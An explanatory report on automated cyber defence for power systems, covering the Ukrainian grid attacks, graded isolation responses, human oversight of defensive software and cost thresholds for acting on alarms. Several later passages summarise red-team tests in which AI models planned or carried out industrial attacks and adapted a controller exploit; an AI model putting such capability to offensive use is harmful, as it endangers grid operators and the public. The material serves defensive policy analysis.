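# Autonomous cyber defence in energy systems: speed, human oversight and the risk of false shutdowns

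## What it means to let a machine defend a power system

Autonomous cyber defence is the use of software that detects an intrusion into a computer network and acts against it without waiting for a person's approval. The action can range from closing one connection to cutting a power station off from its operators. In 2023, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, worked with the Alan Turing Institute on a broader definition, covering systems that harden a network, detect threats, respond to them and recover afterwards "without direct human tasking". Offices have long used automatic blocking of this sort, mostly without controversy. Electricity and heat companies have more reason to hesitate, because some of their computers run turbines, pumps and circuit breakers, and a defensive action against one of those can itself cause a blackout. Whoever decides how much to delegate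 has to compare the damage an attack does while a person is still deciding with the damage an unnecessary defensive action does.

### One intrusion, from the inbox to the substation

On 23 December 2015, intruders cut the power at three Ukrainian distribution companies in the first publicly acknowledged cyber attack to cause an outage. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) compiles the public information about the attack. It comes from SANS, which trains security staff, and E-ISAC, through which North American electricity companies share warnings. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), is based on interviews with people at the companies.

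The intrusion began in information technology (IT), the office side of the business, which includes email, databases, workstations and servers. Apparently more than six months before the outage, employees opened Word and Excel attachments, a pop-up encouraged them to enable macros (small programs inside a document), and the macros installed malware known as BlackEnergy 3. SANS and E-ISAC think the intruders used the malware to log keystrokes and steal passwords, then probably stopped using it and moved about the network as authorised users. According to CISA's alert, however, the companies told the American team that they had found BlackEnergy, but the team could not examine the technical evidence and did not know whether the malware had played any part. Both accounts include the stolen passwords.

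Those passwords opened a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection for remote users, that led from the office network into the control network. The VPN apparently did not require a second proof of identity. The control network was part of the operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. In a distribution company, the central OT system is SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), which the control room uses to monitor and command remote equipment. A remote terminal unit (RTU) at the substation gathers readings from the switchgear and passes commands to it. A dispatcher in the control room sees the readings on an operator screen, the human-machine interface (HMI), and can open a circuit breaker many kilometres away by clicking on it.

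At about 3:35 in the afternoon, the intruders opened breakers from the operators' workstations, which they had taken over, locking the operators out. They hit the three companies within half an hour of one another, and about 225,000 customers lost power. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations for three hours. The intruders also tried to slow the repair. They loaded corrupt firmware onto the converters that carry commands from the SCADA network to substation equipment, so operators could not have closed the breakers remotely even after recovering the control room. They wiped workstations and servers, scheduled backup power supplies to switch off, and swamped a call centre with thousands of calls. The companies switched to manual operation and restored power within hours.

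Substations also contain protection relays, which detect electrical faults and open a breaker within a fraction of a second. Relays did this without anyone's approval long before utilities worried about hackers. They didn't help here because they respond to abnormal currents and voltages, and a valid command to open a breaker may not produce either. SANS and E-ISAC also stress that the intruders caused the outage by operating the control system directly, rather than through any of the malware. By that afternoon, a defender, human or machine, would have had to stop the company's own software from sending a valid command under a real employee's login.

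### Why isolating a computer is different in a plant

When security software finds an infected laptop in an accounts department, it commonly blocks all of the laptop's network traffic except the link to the security team. If the alarm was false, someone loses an afternoon of work. In *OT and ICS Incident Response in the Era of Living-off-the-Land Attacks*, Parsons accepts that isolating machines, killing processes, pulling cables and rebuilding machines from scratch are the right responses in offices, but warns that in operational technology (OT) they can halt production, damage equipment or create unsafe conditions.

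The effect of isolating a machine depends on what the machine does. If an HMI is isolated, the dispatcher can no longer see the process, though it keeps running. If an RTU is isolated, one substation disappears from SCADA. A programmable logic controller, the small computer that regulates a pump or a burner from moment to moment, may depend on readings that reach it over the network. Without them, the process stops or holds its last setting, depending on how its engineers configured it. If a power line's protection relay is out of service, there may be nothing to disconnect the line when a tree falls on it, so operators may have to take the line out of service as well.

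The Ukrainian case offers an uncomfortable comparison. By wiping workstations and corrupting converters, the intruders deprived dispatchers of their view of the grid and their remote control over it. Software that quarantined the same machines by mistake would have deprived them of much the same things, for as long as the quarantine lasted. (Staff can lift a quarantine, at least. The converters were beyond recovery.)

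How much harm this does depends on whether people can run the equipment by hand. Two months after the attack, CISA's alert described all three Ukrainian companies as still operating under constraints. There is also survey evidence, though it covers industry in general and relies on self-assessments. Zorz (2026), in *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack*, reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could keep up safe production in manual mode, without central control, for more than 48 hours. 15% said yes, 34% said partially, and 40% did not know. In a smaller sample, security chiefs all said their plants would keep running through a complete compromise of IT. The questions differ somewhat, so the answers do not flatly contradict each other, but the practitioners are the ones who would have to run the equipment manually.

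Isolation can still be the right response. Parsons argues that containment need not mean shutdown, and that continuing to operate may be safer when the team understands a threat, has contained it, and can see that it is not affecting the physical process. SANS and E-ISAC want utilities to be able to quickly pause control signals from untrusted machines, which is itself an extensive form of isolation.

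### A ladder of responses

The table lists the common defensive actions from mild to drastic. Tripping a generator means disconnecting it from the grid and shutting it down at once. The times are rough orders of magnitude and vary a good deal between plants.

| Response | Cost if there was no attack | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Raise an alert | A few minutes of an analyst's attention, and some of the analyst's trust in the next alert | Nothing to undo |
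| Kill a program | In an office, unsaved work; in a control room, possibly the operator's display or the data behind it | Seconds to minutes, if the program restarts cleanly |
| Block a remote session | An engineer or supplier loses the connection, perhaps in the middle of a repair | Minutes, once someone confirms who was connected |
| Disable an account | One person stops work; with a shared or machine account, so does everyone and everything that logs in with it | Minutes for a person, sometimes hours for a machine account |
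| Isolate a network segment | The control room loses readings from the segment and cannot send commands into it | Minutes if staff can still reach the firewall remotely, hours if they must travel |
| Disconnect a site | A whole substation or plant disappears from SCADA and needs staff on the spot | Hours, since someone should check the site before reconnecting it |
| Trip a generator | The output vanishes at once and other plants must cover it; a plant that also supplies heat stops doing so | Minutes for hydro or a small gas turbine, many hours for a large steam unit |

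The order is less fixed than it looks in a table, because the same action disrupts operations more in some places than in others. Disabling a clerk's account does little harm, but disabling a login shared by a whole shift of dispatchers could be worse than isolating a little-used part of the network. SANS and E-ISAC recommend changing passwords after a theft like the one in Ukraine, but they say operations staff and the equipment vendor should approve the change first, and someone should test how it affects operations.

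Comparing the 2015 intrusion with the ladder shows a second difficulty. The least disruptive responses are available early, when the evidence is weak, and by the time the evidence is overwhelming only the most disruptive ones are left. While the malware was on a few office computers, killing one program would have disrupted almost nothing, but an odd macro in a spreadsheet is hardly proof of a coming blackout. Once the intruders had passwords and VPN access, a defender needed to block sessions and disable accounts, and had to find the right ones among many real users. By mid-afternoon on 23 December, the intruders controlled the operators' own workstations, and stopping their clicks would probably have meant cutting the control room off from its substations.

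Tripping a generator, the top rung, acts directly on the machinery. The actions below it, up to and including disconnecting a site, act on data and, at least in principle, leave the machinery to its local controls. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) places the limit of current grid practice at about this point: automatic actions typically stay within the network, and software may not alter relay logic or operate physical switches unless a person authorises it. That limit is sensible, but Parsons's examples show that an action confined to the network can still stop a plant.

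### Playbooks, alarms and agents

People use "automation" for at least three things in this field. The oldest is the fixed rule, or playbook, a response written in advance that software runs when set conditions are met. For example, a playbook might close any remote session into the control network that has been open for four hours. SANS and E-ISAC recommend a rule of roughly this form, alongside a manual disconnect. A playbook can act without anyone's approval, but it involves no judgement. Engineers can read it, test it and know what it will do. It goes wrong in situations its author didn't foresee, such as an emergency repair that takes a supplier's technician more than five hours.

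Developers train a model on records of ordinary activity, and it scores new activity by how far it departs from those records. If a dispatcher's account logged in at an odd hour and then addressed a dozen substations in quick succession, it would score high and raise an alarm, even if nobody had written a rule for that pattern. The typical error is the false positive, an alarm set off by harmless activity. Restoring supply after a storm can cause one, because the control room also does many unusual things in quick succession.

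An agent also chooses the response. For the same suspicious session, it might close the session, disable the account, isolate the segment or keep watching, depending on what it estimates each would achieve. CSET's study focused on agents built with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that lower a numerical penalty. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also drive agents. CSET noted in 2023 that researchers had largely neglected autonomous action in favour of autonomous detection.

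Yazdinejad and colleagues focus less on the technique a system uses than on who decides what it does. They do not count a platform as agentic if it isolates a machine by rule, even within milliseconds, because the person who wrote the rule made the decision. In practice the categories overlap. A company can connect a trained model's alarm to a playbook, so that a high score isolates a computer automatically. This setup involves no agent, but it acts on a statistical guess without human review and responds the same way however doubtful the guess.

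### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before the machine takes it. A human on the loop watches the machine act by itself and can stop or reverse the action. If the Ukrainian companies had run defensive software on the VPN, an in-the-loop system would have displayed a request to close the session and waited for approval, while an on-the-loop system would have closed the session and notified somebody afterwards.

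Which of them makes sense depends heavily on the last column of the table. A person watching a machine that closes remote sessions can supervise it, since they can reopen a session in minutes. If the machine trips steam turbines, the person is closer to being informed than supervising, because by the time they object the turbine is already running down and the restart will take hours. Approval in advance avoids this problem, but the request may arrive at three in the morning, or the person who receives it may know less about the session than the software does.

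A company can set different levels of autonomy for different equipment and tasks. Darktrace, a security vendor, advertises an OT product that customers can set to act autonomously or to wait for human confirmation, device by device or subnet by subnet. The company also says that the product blocks only the anomalous behaviour and lets equipment keep running, but this is a seller's claim, not evidence of how well it works. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Idaho National Laboratory, bases the degree of automation on the consequences of the action. Actions such as autonomous protection may need a fallback and manual conditions, whereas a customer's energy report can tolerate more automation. Official advice is similar. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), co-written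 with eight other agencies in seven countries, tells operators to limit active AI control of OT without a human in the loop.

### What energy companies use now

Playbooks and alarms are in ordinary use. In July 2026, Yazdinejad and colleagues described rule-based responses at machine speed as current practice and said tools that adapt their response to context were beginning to appear within tight limits. They called fully agentic defence "largely conceptual or early stage". Three years earlier, CSET had found no system in operational use anywhere that met its demanding definition of autonomous cyber defence.

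CISA's guidance sorts AI uses by the Purdue Model, a standard map of industrial networks that runs from sensors and actuators at level 0, through local controllers and SCADA, up to business systems at levels 4 and 5. Predictive models typically work at the lower levels, where they look for failing equipment or plan maintenance. The guidance places autonomous defence only among the business systems, even when it defends the plant.

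Figures on adoption are soft, and none of those below reports energy companies separately. Nozomi Networks (2026), which sells OT security and co-sponsored the survey it cites, reports that 87.7% of respondents were using, evaluating, piloting or planning AI for OT security. This is a very broad category, and only 7.9% had deployed AI for more than one function. For security operations centres in general, the teams that watch a company's networks, Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* puts the use of AI tools at 79% and their inclusion in a defined workflow at 36%. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* comes closest to measuring how much authority AI has. About 9% of practitioners said that AI in their centre could act independently, around 60% that it could act with human approval, and roughly a quarter that it only made recommendations. Executives were twice as likely, at 18%, to believe that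 their AI had high autonomy, so some boards may think they have delegated more than they have.

A more basic obstacle in plants is the lack of monitoring data. Fewer than 10% of OT networks worldwide have any monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*, which summarises findings from the industrial security firm Dragos. In 30% of the incidents Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began with a hunch that something was wrong, and in most cases nobody had recorded the data that could have confirmed an attack. An agent in such a network would have no data to act on. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition, accordingly lists AI-enabled defence in OT, alongside baseline security, among the goals the coalition wants the US government to help achieve.

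## How fast attacks move and where defenders lose time

The usual argument for letting defensive software act alone is that people are too slow. The engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash, which led a three-year research programme for Britain's defence laboratory, warns in *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) that human defenders will soon be too few to "respond at the required pace and scale".

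CrowdStrike (2026), a large seller of security software, reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes, 65% faster than the year before. Breakout time runs from an intruder's first access to the first move onto another machine. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in another intrusion data began leaving the network within four minutes. An analyst who gets an alert at three in the morning may well need more than half an hour to open a laptop and look up what the affected machine is for.

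Delay also leaves an energy company with fewer mild responses, as it did in Ukraine in 2015. A small automatic action may therefore spare the company a large one later, even if the small action is wrong fairly often. Avoiding the larger action is a better reason to automate than speed for its own sake.

AI will probably shorten the interval further. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test by the consultancy Booz Allen in an isolated industrial laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They reached the control network in just over 16 minutes, starting from a compromise at the network's perimeter.

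### Detection, decision and action

A defender's delay has three parts. Detection runs from the intruder's first access to the alarm, decision from the alarm to the choice of a response, and action from that choice until the response takes effect:

total delay = detection + decision + action

Letting software choose the response shortens only the time between the alarm and the decision. Suppose an alarm goes off 10 minutes after first access, an analyst takes 40 minutes to decide, and isolating the machine takes one minute. The analyst finishes after 51 minutes and the software after about 11. If the intruder moves to another machine at minute 29, only the software acts in time. If the alarm instead goes off after 14 days, the 40 minutes saved are about 0.2% of the total, and the intruder left the first machine long before the alarm.

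Better monitoring can shorten detection, and firewalls that staff control remotely can shorten action. But a company has to pay for those separately, and they help a human analyst as much as they help software. When a vendor promises a response in milliseconds, that time is normally measured from the alarm, so it excludes detection.

During the 2015 attack in Ukraine, dispatchers at one company watched the pointer move across a screen by itself and open breakers. They understood immediately what was happening, but the intruders had locked them out of their workstations. This delay came entirely from being unable to act, so deciding faster would not have helped.

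### What the published figures measure

CrowdStrike's half-hour seems at odds with another widely quoted figure, the median dwell time of 14 days in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Dwell time is how long an intruder is in a network before anyone detects them, and the median was 11 days the year before. The 14-day figure comes from the 2025 casework of Mandiant, Google's incident response business, which spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations that year. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired under false identities.

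Both numbers can be right, because an intruder might reach a second machine in half an hour and then go unnoticed for two weeks. Each also comes from a skewed set of cases. CrowdStrike's average leaves out intrusions that software blocked on the first machine, because there was no breakout to time. Mandiant investigates after customers call for help, which they seldom do when their own tools stop an attack within a minute. Both companies sell protection against the attacks they measure. Their figures may still be accurate, but they describe attacks that at least partly succeeded, mostly in office networks.

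Criminals often divide the work of an attack, with one group breaking in and a second running the ransomware. Mandiant reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is mostly because the first group now installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The second group still has to explore the network, find the backups and spread, so people may still have time to respond.

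The defender has still lost the eight hours when an infection was only a nuisance. Kutscher advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as signs of a second, worse intrusion. Automated decisions would help here, because the alarm already exists and the right response (killing a program, isolating an office computer) causes little disruption. Alerts surely spent some of those 14 days waiting in a queue. Dwell statistics tend to count that wait as slow detection rather than slow decision-making, so they probably understate how much time automation could save. In 48% of Mandiant's cases, however, the victim first learned of the intrusion from outside the organisation, which suggests that any internal alarm had either failed or gone unread.

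Intruders are also getting in faster. In August, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that groups linked to China had exploited critical flaws within 24 hours of someone publishing a working demonstration. Mandiant estimates that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available. These findings are reasons to patch faster and expose fewer devices, but they are little help in deciding who should approve a response once an intruder is inside.

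Dragos puts the average dwell time of ransomware in industrial networks at 42 days. Process Online's *OT cyber adversaries increasing real-world impact* (2026), which covers Dragos's findings, reports that organisations with full visibility of their OT networks take five days to detect and contain an attack. Dragos sells monitoring for these networks, and organisations with full visibility are probably better staffed and prepared in other ways, so monitoring may not explain all 37 days of the difference. If it explained only a tenth, it would still save almost four days, far more than an analyst's 40 minutes.

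### Detection and containment at industrial sites

The SANS surveys come closest to timing each stage of an incident in plants. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) divides it into three intervals and gives the share of affected organisations in each time range. The table combines the ranges above one week, and its rows add up to slightly more than 100% because of rounding.

| Interval | Under 6 hours | 6–24 hours | 2–7 days | Over a week | Unknown |
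|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise to detection | 27% | 22% | 14% | 25% | 13% |
| Detection to containment | 25% | 40% | 13% | 15% | 8% |
| Containment to full recovery | 13% | 24% | 22% | 34% | 8% |

The second interval includes both the decision and the action, and the survey does not separate them, so automating decisions could save at most the whole interval. For most organisations that is a matter of hours, which is significant when an intruder needs 29 minutes to spread. A quarter of organisations took more than a week to notice an intrusion.

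The distribution of detection and containment times does not support Christopher's conclusion that organisations on average detect and contain an incident within 48 hours. Only 49% detected the incident within a day, so no more than about half can be known to have completed both stages within two days. If most of the organisations that detected the incident quickly were slow to contain it, the share could be as low as 14%.

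According to Zorz, 41% of incidents in the 2026 survey were detected within 24 hours, down from more than half in both previous years, and SANS calls this the first slowdown it has recorded. However, the 2025 figure was actually 49%, and only about 70 of that year's 330 respondents had an incident to report. With so few, chance alone could produce an eight-point fall. It is safer to conclude that detection has stopped improving.

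Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, lists the seven vendors that sponsored the 2026 survey, several of which sell monitoring tools for industrial networks. Dedicated OT detection platforms found 38% of the incidents and IT perimeter tools found 31%. Human operators noticed something in 20%. Where an operator's suspicion was the only alarm, software that needs a signal before it acts would not have responded.

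Dragos' *Launched* (2026), the announcement of the firm's yearly review, helps to explain the slow detection. Dragos found adequate monitoring of the control network in only 46% of its assessments. In 56% of its penetration tests, the testers misused tools already present on the system without setting off an alert. 82% of organisations had no clear criteria for when an odd reading from the plant should start a cyber investigation. This lack of criteria delays decisions, and the delay is hard to automate away because a pump's strange behaviour usually comes from a fault in the pump itself.

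### The attacks on the Ukrainian grid

In the 2015 attack, the intruders apparently prepared for more than six months, then struck all three companies within half an hour. Later attacks followed the same pattern.

The next attack could run without a human operator. Shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, malware known as Industroyer opened breakers at a transmission substation north of Kyiv, cutting off roughly a fifth of the city's electricity consumption for about an hour. The Slovak security firm ESET found that the malware could send commands in the substation equipment's own protocols at a preset time. A data wiper was set to run an hour or two later. The first breakers probably opened within seconds of the preset time, too fast for any dispatcher to prevent. But the intruders had apparently been in the network for months, and the malware had to be in place before it could act.

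Two more attacks followed in 2022. In April, ESET and Ukraine's computer emergency response team found a new version of Industroyer at an energy company. Its makers had compiled it on 23 March and scheduled it to run on the evening of 8 April. The intruders had been in the network since February at the latest. The defenders said they stopped the attack before it cut any power.

The second attack succeeded. Mandiant reported in 2023 that the intruders had entered another utility by June 2022 and had access to its SCADA system for up to three months. On 10 October, a day of Russian missile strikes across the country, they used the utility's own SCADA software to run commands that probably opened breakers. Two days later they wiped computers on the utility's office network.

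An automatic decision in the final seconds might have helped in December 2016 or October 2022, but only if a detection system had raised an alarm at that moment and could distinguish the malicious commands from a dispatcher's. An alarm during the preceding weeks would have given an ordinary analyst days to think. The main delay was in detecting the intruders, which was harder because they used valid passwords and the companies' own software.

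Attackers take this long partly because a grid is hard to understand. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* reports Dragos's finding that several state-aligned groups spent 2025 mapping control loops. They looked for engineering workstations and copied configuration and alarm files. Dragos says one group it tracks went on to target distributed energy systems in Poland. Defenders have a chance to detect attackers when they copy these files, since few people in a plant have any reason to do so.

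### How much time each kind of attack leaves

The times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Attack | Time inside the network before launch | Time from launch to serious harm | What a person can still approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wiping | Usually days to months | Seconds to minutes per machine; minutes for a whole network if the wiper spreads by itself | Most responses before launch; afterwards, only protection for machines the wiper has not reached |
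| Ransomware | Hours to weeks | Minutes to hours, depending on the number of files | Most responses before launch; during encryption, isolation of part of the network |
| Traffic flood | None | Seconds | Adjustments to filters that are already running |
| Breaker opening | Months in the Ukrainian cases | Under a second per breaker; minutes for a series by hand, seconds by script | Most responses before launch; during a manual series, cutting the remote link |

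Wipers can be very fast. NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in June 2017, took down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. Ransomware is usually slower because it has to encrypt files. In 2022 the software company Splunk timed ten ransomware families encrypting about 100,000 files. The median time was just under 43 minutes, though the fastest family needed less than six. A person already at a screen could save much of a network from the median family but very little from the fastest.

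Unlike the other attacks, a flood doesn't require the attacker to enter the victim's network. Analysts therefore have no earlier stage to detect, and the victim stays offline while a response awaits approval. However, the harm mostly stops when the traffic does, and a control network with no direct link to the internet should keep running. The case for automatic decisions is strongest for floods and self-spreading wipers. It is weaker for breaker opening, even though energy companies fear that attack most, because people have a chance to stop it during the long preparation, but not in the final minute.

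### If AI shortens the preparation

That conclusion depends on attackers continuing to need months. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports on October tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about possible industrial targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Of nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others, which Frenos counted as frontier systems, succeeded in between 17.9% and 31.9%. Among models with downloadable weights, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%. Frenos did not name the models, which makes the results hard for others to reproduce.

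The test covered only planning, so the models never had to deal with an unexpected firewall or a defender who noticed them. But Frenos used a fairly simple setup to guide the models, and its co-founder Harry Thomas thinks a more capable one could have raised the scores. Thomas also points out that AI "doesn't have the problem with patience". A patient agent could map a plant slowly enough to avoid alarms, and the defender's problem would again be detection.

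In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well seven AI models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, could carry out attacks on two cyber ranges, which are networks built for attack tests. One required a 32-step attack on a corporate network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing budget added roughly the same amount of progress, without levelling off, so an attacker with money can partly make up for a weaker model.

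Attackers still need time to adapt an attack to different equipment. Kovacs (2026), in *Porting a PLC Exploit With AI Takes Hours and Hundreds of Dollars*, describes how researchers at the security firm Forescout used Anthropic's Claude to adapt an attack from one model of industrial controller to another by the same maker. The work took hours and left the device unusable. That result would not give an attacker quiet control of a burner, but it might be enough for one who only wanted to stop it. Hours are still much faster than older methods. A security executive at Nozomi Networks, quoted by Sabin (2026) in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, says attackers might once have had to obtain such a device or pore over its manuals.

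Whether an attack causes damage or only nuisance also depends on how well the attacker knows the industrial process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on about forty industrial incidents that Kaspersky, the Russian security company, collected for the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary phishing, backdoors and ransomware. But at an Israeli food producer, an intruder switched two refrigeration valves to manual and held them open, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. The intruder needed to know which valves to open. If AI models can supply such knowledge on demand, and the Frenos result suggests that some nearly can, the months of preparation could shrink to days or hours. Booz Allen's 16-minute figure came from a laboratory, but it is increasingly risky for defenders to plan on having weeks.

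### The claim about milliseconds

Yazdinejad and colleagues suggest a far shorter deadline for the grid, writing that software may need to isolate a compromised substation "within milliseconds to prevent cascading failures". They cite no source for this, and the timescale is that of electrical faults. When a tree touches a power line, a current far above normal flows at once. On a high-voltage line, the protection relay and the breaker have to cut it off within roughly a tenth of a second, or it may damage equipment and throw nearby generators out of step with the grid. An intruder in the substation's computers causes no such current, and the substation can carry its normal load for months with the intruder inside.

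The word "isolate" is also ambiguous. It can mean cutting a substation's data links, which leaves the power flowing, or opening its breakers, which disconnects it electrically and can push load onto neighbouring lines. The intruders in Ukraine were trying to do the second. Yazdinejad and colleagues presumably mean the first, since their own case study leaves physical switching to a person. Cutting data links in milliseconds is technically easy, but it is only worth doing that fast if the intruder is about to send a harmful command.

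Once the commands begin, a delay of seconds usually matters a great deal. In 2015 the intruders clicked through breakers one after another, so cutting the link after the first few would have kept many of the others closed. Stopping a script like Industroyer would have required a response within a second or two, which is too fast for a person. If the open breakers then overload other lines, the overload typically takes seconds to minutes to spread, and relays respond to it the same way whether a storm or an intruder started it.

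A device that checks each command before the breaker receives it has only milliseconds to do so. It could, for example, automatically hold any request to open a fifth breaker within one minute until a dispatcher confirms it by telephone. A person would still make the decision, but the hold would delay dispatchers on the rare day when they need to disconnect customers quickly.

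## When acting at once is worth the risk of being wrong

In decision theory, the choice between acting on an alarm at once and waiting for a person depends on three numbers: the probability p that the alarm is real, the loss C from an unnecessary action, and the extra loss L from waiting.

L covers only the damage that the delay adds, which can be much less than the damage of the whole attack. If an attack would cost 20 million and there is a one-in-five chance that the intruder will strike before the analyst decides, L is 4 million. If the intruder still needs a month to find the right breakers, L for a 40-minute delay is close to zero, however bad the eventual blackout would be.

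### The threshold

| | Alarm is real | Alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0 | C |
| Wait for a person | L | 0 |

The action also costs something during a real attack. But the company would have to take it anyway, now or after the person approves, so that cost appears in both rows and cancels out. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives:

expected cost of acting at once = (1 − p) × C

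expected cost of waiting = p × L

Acting is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides and dividing by C + L gives the rule:

act at once if p > C / (C + L)

How likely an alarm must be to be real before acting at once is justified depends only on the ratio of the harm from a mistake to the harm from a delay. If the two are equally harmful, the alarm must be more likely real than false. If a delay is nine times as harmful as a mistake, a 10% chance that the alarm is real is enough.

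The derivation assumes that a real attack would have required this action anyway, which is often untrue of drastic actions. For example, a real infection on a few office computers can be no reason to disconnect a substation. For that decision, p should be the probability of an attack that calls for disconnection, which may be far lower than the probability of any attack.

The derivation also assumes that the person always decides correctly. To relax this, let f be the chance that the person approves an unnecessary action, m the chance that they dismiss a real attack, and M the extra loss if nobody acts at all. Waiting now costs fC on average when the alarm is false, and (1 − m)L + mM when it is real. The rule becomes:

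act at once if p > (1 − f)C / [(1 − f)C + (1 − m)L + mM]

For an action with a C of 1 million and an L of 4 million, the simple threshold is 20%. If the reviewer wrongly approves 10% of unnecessary actions and dismisses 20% of real attacks, and a dismissed attack costs 20 million, the threshold falls to about 11%. Both kinds of error lower it, because wrong approvals let some unnecessary actions through despite the review, and wrong dismissals make waiting more expensive.

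*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a similar criterion for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Applying it requires the miss and false-alarm rates of both, the prior probability of a failure, and the consequences of right and wrong decisions. A company may be able to measure its software's error rates on old data, but it will seldom have comparable figures for its night-shift operators.

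### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that catches 99% of attacks sounds as if its alarms should be right 99% of the time. They can be wrong 99% of the time, because p also depends on the base rate, the share of all observed events that are really attacks. If b is the base rate, d the share of attacks the detector catches, and a the share of harmless events that set it off, Bayes' theorem gives:

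p = bd / [bd + (1 − b)a]

When attacks are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is almost 1, so even a small a can dominate the result.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calculates what share of alarms would be real in an imaginary office with a couple of dozen users, whose computers produce a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records involve an intrusion. If the detector caught every intrusion and raised false alarms on one harmless event in 100,000, 66% of alarms would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers this only to 58%. Raising the false alarm rate to one in 1,000 lowers it to about 2%, even if the detector misses nothing.

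Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit how useful a detector can be. The base rate of two intrusions a day was an assumption, and the detectors of that period are obsolete, but the arithmetic still holds. Intrusions are presumably much rarer in a substation, but control traffic is more repetitive than office traffic, which should make false alarms easier to avoid.

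### Two detectors and two actions

Suppose 100 of 10 million events are malicious and a detector catches 99 of them. If it raises an alarm on 0.1% of harmless events, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of its alarms are real. A more precise detector that catches the same 99 but raises an alarm on only one harmless event in a million produces about 10 false alarms, and about 91% of its alarms are real.

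In this example, the software can block a remote session or disconnect a substation, and the costs are invented. Wrongly blocking a session costs 500, while leaving a malicious one open until a person decides costs 100,000. Wrongly disconnecting a substation costs 1 million, while waiting for a person to decide during a real attack costs 4 million. The table shows what each policy would cost over the 10 million events.

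| Action | False alarms per harmless event | Share of alarms that are real | Threshold | Cost of acting on every alarm | Cost of always waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block a session | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 5 million | 9.9 million |
| Block a session | 1 in a million | 91% | 0.5% | 5,000 | 9.9 million |
| Disconnect a substation | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 20% | 10 billion | 396 million |
| Disconnect a substation | 1 in a million | 91% | 20% | 10 million | 396 million |

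Blocking sessions automatically is justified even with the poor detector, which blocks about a hundred legitimate sessions for every malicious one. Disconnecting the substation automatically is justified only with the precise detector. A company could therefore reasonably let its software block sessions but forbid it to disconnect the substation in response to the same alarms.

The case for blocking sessions with the poor detector depends on the cost of a wrongful block, though. If it were 1,000 instead of 500, waiting would be slightly cheaper. But waiting also means that somebody has to review 10,000 alarms, which would take about 6,700 hours at 40 minutes each. The real alarms would sit in the queue with the rest, so L would rise. Automatic action also creates work for staff, who have to deal with the people whose sessions it cut. CISA warns that alarm errors from AI can distract operators,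 lead to further human error and cause unnecessary downtime.

If only one event in 10 million is malicious, the share of the precise detector's alarms that are real drops from 91% to 9%, which is below the threshold for disconnecting a substation. The same product could therefore be reliable enough to disconnect substations at a company that is attacked often but not at one that is rarely attacked.

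Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue for judging detectors by expected cost rather than by false alarm rate. They use performance curves similar to those of real detectors in a 1998 test sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency. The test network, modelled on an air force base, had 43 attempted intrusions in 660,000 sessions. If ignoring an intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm, the better detector has its lowest expected cost at its most sensitive setting, which raises false alarms on 15 in 100,000 harmless sessions. At that setting, about a quarter of its alarms would be real, and missed intrusions would account for some 98% of the expected cost.

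Axelsson was concerned about a single security officer who stops believing the alarms, and three false alarms out of four may well be too many for that officer. Software that blocks sessions responds the same way however many false alarms came before, so expected loss is the better guide for an automatic action that does little harm when it is wrong. But the result depends mostly on the ratio of 500, and for a substation the ratio could be closer to 4.

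### When more evidence is worth the delay

Software can also look for more evidence before it acts or calls a person. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes the same option in medicine, using two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. A doctor withholds treatment when the probability is below the lower threshold, treats at once when it is above the upper one, and orders a test when it is in between.

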